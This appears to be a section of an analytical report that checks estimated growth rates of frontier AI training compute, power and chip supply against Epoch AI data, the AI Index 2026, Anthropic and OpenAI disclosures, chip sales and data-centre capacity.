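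The breakdown also leaves out chip utilization. Epoch found that it grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but had data for only 22 models. Including utilization would bring the product of the separate rates to 4.0.

The number of chips has grown more slowly than power, at 1.69 times a year against 2.1. Newer chips draw more electricity, which explains some of the difference, but Epoch puts that increase at only a few percent a year, enough to raise the expected growth in power to about 1.8 times a year. The choice of models explains part of the remaining gap. When Epoch limited the analysis to the top five models, the number of chips accounted for 48% of compute growth instead of 40%, which implies that chip numbers grew roughly 1.9 times a year. Power per chip may also be rising faster than it used to. Nvidia's B200, which began shipping in late 2024, is rated at 1,000 watts, against 700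 for the H100 of two years earlier, an increase of about 20% a year. The estimates also overlap, since the top of Epoch's 80% range for chip numbers is 1.91 times a year, which is within the interval for power.

Compute growth of 4.2 times a year is consistent with power doubling annually. Chip efficiency has improved by 26 to 40% a year and training time has grown by 26 to 53%, depending on the models counted. The relation from the Epoch and EPRI forecast gives power growth of 2.6 times a year with the lowest pair of rates and 2.0 with the highest. The AI Index's compute rate of 5.3 times a year would give 2.5 to 3.3, which is above 2.4, the highest upper bound in any of Epoch's intervals for frontier power.

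## Checks from company disclosures, chip sales and data centres

Epoch's trends for compute, data and power all come from one database of models, so the same error could affect all three even if they agree. Company statements, chip sales and data-center records provide a check that depends less on that database. They are consistent with training compute growing 4 to 5 times a year up to mid-2025, but they give little reason to assume the largest runs have kept up that pace since.

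### The AI Index 2026

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has new charts of training compute, dataset size and power, but its sections on models, computing capacity and training energy don't repeat any of the three doubling times. For compute and power, Stanford HAI writes only that they have grown by several orders of magnitude. In the chapter's overview, it puts the growth of "the computing power behind these models" at roughly 3.3 times a year since 2022. That figure measures the world's supply of AI chips, whatever their owners use them for, so it is not an update to the earlier figure of 5.3 times a year.

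The trends have also become harder to update. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models, and power data are missing for many of the newest models. For these models, Epoch has to estimate compute with less precise methods.

Epoch adds older models to its database as it finds them, so the data keeps changing after each edition of the AI Index. For 2024, Stanford HAI counted 61 notable models in the 2025 edition and 98 in the 2026 edition. At least 37 of those 98 models were therefore missing from the data when Stanford HAI reported a five-month doubling time.

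Late additions also undermine a comparison in the new edition. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models from 2025 and concludes that developers released fewer than in 2024. But Epoch has had an extra year to add models from 2024, and the count for that year was 61 at a similar stage. Epoch has since added a cost criterion, so the counts are not fully comparable, but 2025 may well end up ahead.

### GPT-5, GPT-4.5 and GPT-6

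OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

Epoch attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training. Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge body of text and then post-train it to follow instructions and solve problems. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models such as o1 then made post-training far more productive. Epoch roughly estimates that a developer could use them to cut pretraining compute tenfold without losing performance. For example, with $2 million of post-training spending on each, a model that cost $20 million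 to pretrain could match an older one that cost $200 million to pretrain.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks the company lacked the time, the post-training data and the computing power for experiments, while competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in coding. Developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably still took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

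Hardware was also a constraint, because another hundredfold increase would have required about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Epoch analyst Josh You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and would have needed at least 200,000 of them for such a run. He called tying up so many chips "pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Finishing the run in 90 days at 40% of peak speed would take about 325,000 H100s.

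Other leading models followed the same pattern as GPT-5. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Even tripling over that period would mean growth of only 1.6 times a year, compared with 5 times a year for the largest models. The models trained with the most compute were not always the best, so the trend for the largest models is a poor guide to how much compute a leading model needs.

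Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers could scale post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match pretraining in eight months, and further scaling would then noticeably increase the total.

OpenAI's own figures give only indirect evidence on GPT-6. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before post-training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosures, gives a loss of 0.876 for GPT-4.5 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A larger training run would lower the loss, but better data or algorithms would too, so these numbers can't confirm Epoch's forecast.

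### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic made the clearest company statement about recent training compute on December 4, 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's pretraining losses in response to OpenAI's. He also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. These include models that set new performance records, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* notes. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same point that day, and IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he accepted a competitive disadvantage in revealing the figure.

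Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, from July 2025, is five times that limit, which is only 2.6 times its estimate for GPT-4o, from May 2024. Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains in capability than larger training runs have. Anthropic still needs a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used in post-training.

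The word "most" allows for exceptions, so the statement does not contradict Epoch's frontier trend, which covers only the five largest models at any time. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an online discussion of the disclosure, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10^26.

Nesov also halved an earlier guess about the hardware used for the Claude Opus 4 series' initial training, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. Part of the revision concerned the number format. Chips before Nvidia's latest generation typically perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so an outsider's estimate can be off by a factor of two if it assumes the wrong format, even with the right number of chips.

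### Which errors change a growth rate

Overestimates affect a doubling time only if they change over the period. If every estimate is *k* times too high, each point on the logarithmic chart sits log₁₀ *k* too high. The whole trend line moves up and its slope stays the same. But if the overestimate itself grows by a factor of *h* each year, the slope changes too:

measured growth = true growth × *h*

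For models spread evenly over six years, the table shows what a measured growth rate of 5 times a year would mean under three assumptions about the errors.

| Error in the compute estimates | True growth per year | True doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All 3 times too high | 5.0 times | 5.2 months |
| Accurate at first, with an overestimate that grows steadily to 3 times | 4.2 times | 5.8 months |
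| Accurate for four years, then 3 times too high for two | 3.9 times | 6.1 months |

The error in the estimates is more likely to be growing than constant, because developers disclose less than they used to and estimates from benchmark scores run too high when algorithms improve. Epoch's selection of the top five models could add to the error, since a model with an inflated estimate is more likely to make the list. This effect grows as developers disclose less.

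Kaplan's correction probably has little effect on the current growth rate of 5 times a year, though. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Errors about the 2026 Claude models would matter more if Epoch extended the trend line to include them.

### Chip sales and the share used for training

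Developers can only train on chips that someone has made and installed, so chip sales offer a check on training growth. Epoch AI converts sales into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing capacity. The conversion uses the chips' stated specifications, and Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* describes it as an imperfect proxy for real performance.

The AI Index's growth figure of 3.3 times a year comes from a line fitted to quarterly sales since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 for this figure. The average includes the 2023 boom, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You found growth of only 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees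 signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips.

Other figures support the slower rate. Spending by the largest cloud companies has grown about 70% a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Multiplying the two (1.7 × 1.49) suggests that the computing power they buy grows about 2.5 times a year. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the total stock of chips grew 2.6 times in a year.

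The stock at the end of 2025 was probably larger than Stanford HAI's total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Its quarterly total rises by 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 but by only 0.5 million in the fourth, which suggests that some sales were still missing from the data. Epoch AI later put the total at about 20 million, nearly three times the 6.9 million at the end of 2024.

The compute for one training run depends on four things:

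training compute = speed of the world's chip stock × share of the stock used × utilization × training time

The growth rates of these factors multiply. At constant utilization, training compute can grow faster than the stock only if developers devote a larger share of the stock to one run or train for longer.

| Growth of training compute | Growth of chip stock | Growth of share, if training time grows 1.4 times a year | Growth of share, if training time stops growing |
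|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3.3 times | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 5 times | 2.6 times | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |
| 4.2 times | 2.6 times | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |

While chip supply grew 3.3 times a year, longer training runs could account for almost all of the difference between that rate and the growth in training compute. Supply now grows more slowly, so for training compute to grow 5 times a year, the largest run's share of chip supply must grow by about 40% a year. Once runs stop getting longer, that share must nearly double every year.

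The world's supply of AI chips still leaves plenty of room for training runs to grow. If xAI trained Grok 4 for 100 days at 40% utilization, it needed the equivalent of about 146,000 H100s, or 1.5% of all the AI chips sold by the end of March 2025. But a developer can only use chips it owns or can rent. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which Epoch estimates was 10 to 15% of the world's working supply. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably had less than half of that supply.

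Leading developers are increasing their share of the world's compute. As an illustration, Epoch supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry did nearly the same. That would require spending on chips and data centers to grow about 2.7-fold a year, starting from nearly $1 trillion, if chip prices keep improving at the current rate.

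### Company spending and the largest data centers

The growth rates for individual companies and sites fall between those of the chip supply and Epoch's compute trend, except for growth in record data-center power.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's data-center power, 2023 to 2025 | 3.1 times | 7.4 months |
| OpenAI's computing capacity, 2023 to 2025 | 4.1 times | 5.9 months |
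| OpenAI's compute spending | 3 times | 7.6 months |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4 times | 6.0 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest data center | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Power of the largest data center | 2.3 times | 10 months |

The OpenAI power figures are the firmest because the company disclosed them itself. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch converted these figures to computing capacity using an assumed mix of chips. The spending rates come from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

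Spending and computing capacity can grow at different rates. Better chips provide more computing per dollar, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, and rental prices per GPU-hour rose by about 30% in early 2026. A company's total capacity also doesn't show how much it used for any one training run. Transformer cites an estimate that OpenAI used 44% of its compute to answer users' requests. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5, even though the company's total capacity was growing about fourfold a year.

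Data centers are a closer comparison, because developers usually find it more efficient to train a large model at one site. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives a doubling time of seven months for the record in computing capacity since August 2024, and ten months for the record in power. The power figure is close to Epoch's 11.2 months for the power draw of frontier training runs. The gap between the two growth rates implies that computing capacity per watt rises by about 40% a year, in line with Epoch's estimates of chip efficiency.

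The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had an estimated capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026. If training compute had grown 5 times a year since Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Colossus 2 could complete that run in about 12 weeks at 40% utilization, but only if xAI used the entire site, and it had already agreed to rent part of it to Anthropic. You (2025) did not expect even a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027, while growth of 5 times a year from Grok 4 would have taken the largest run's total training compute past that level in December 2025.
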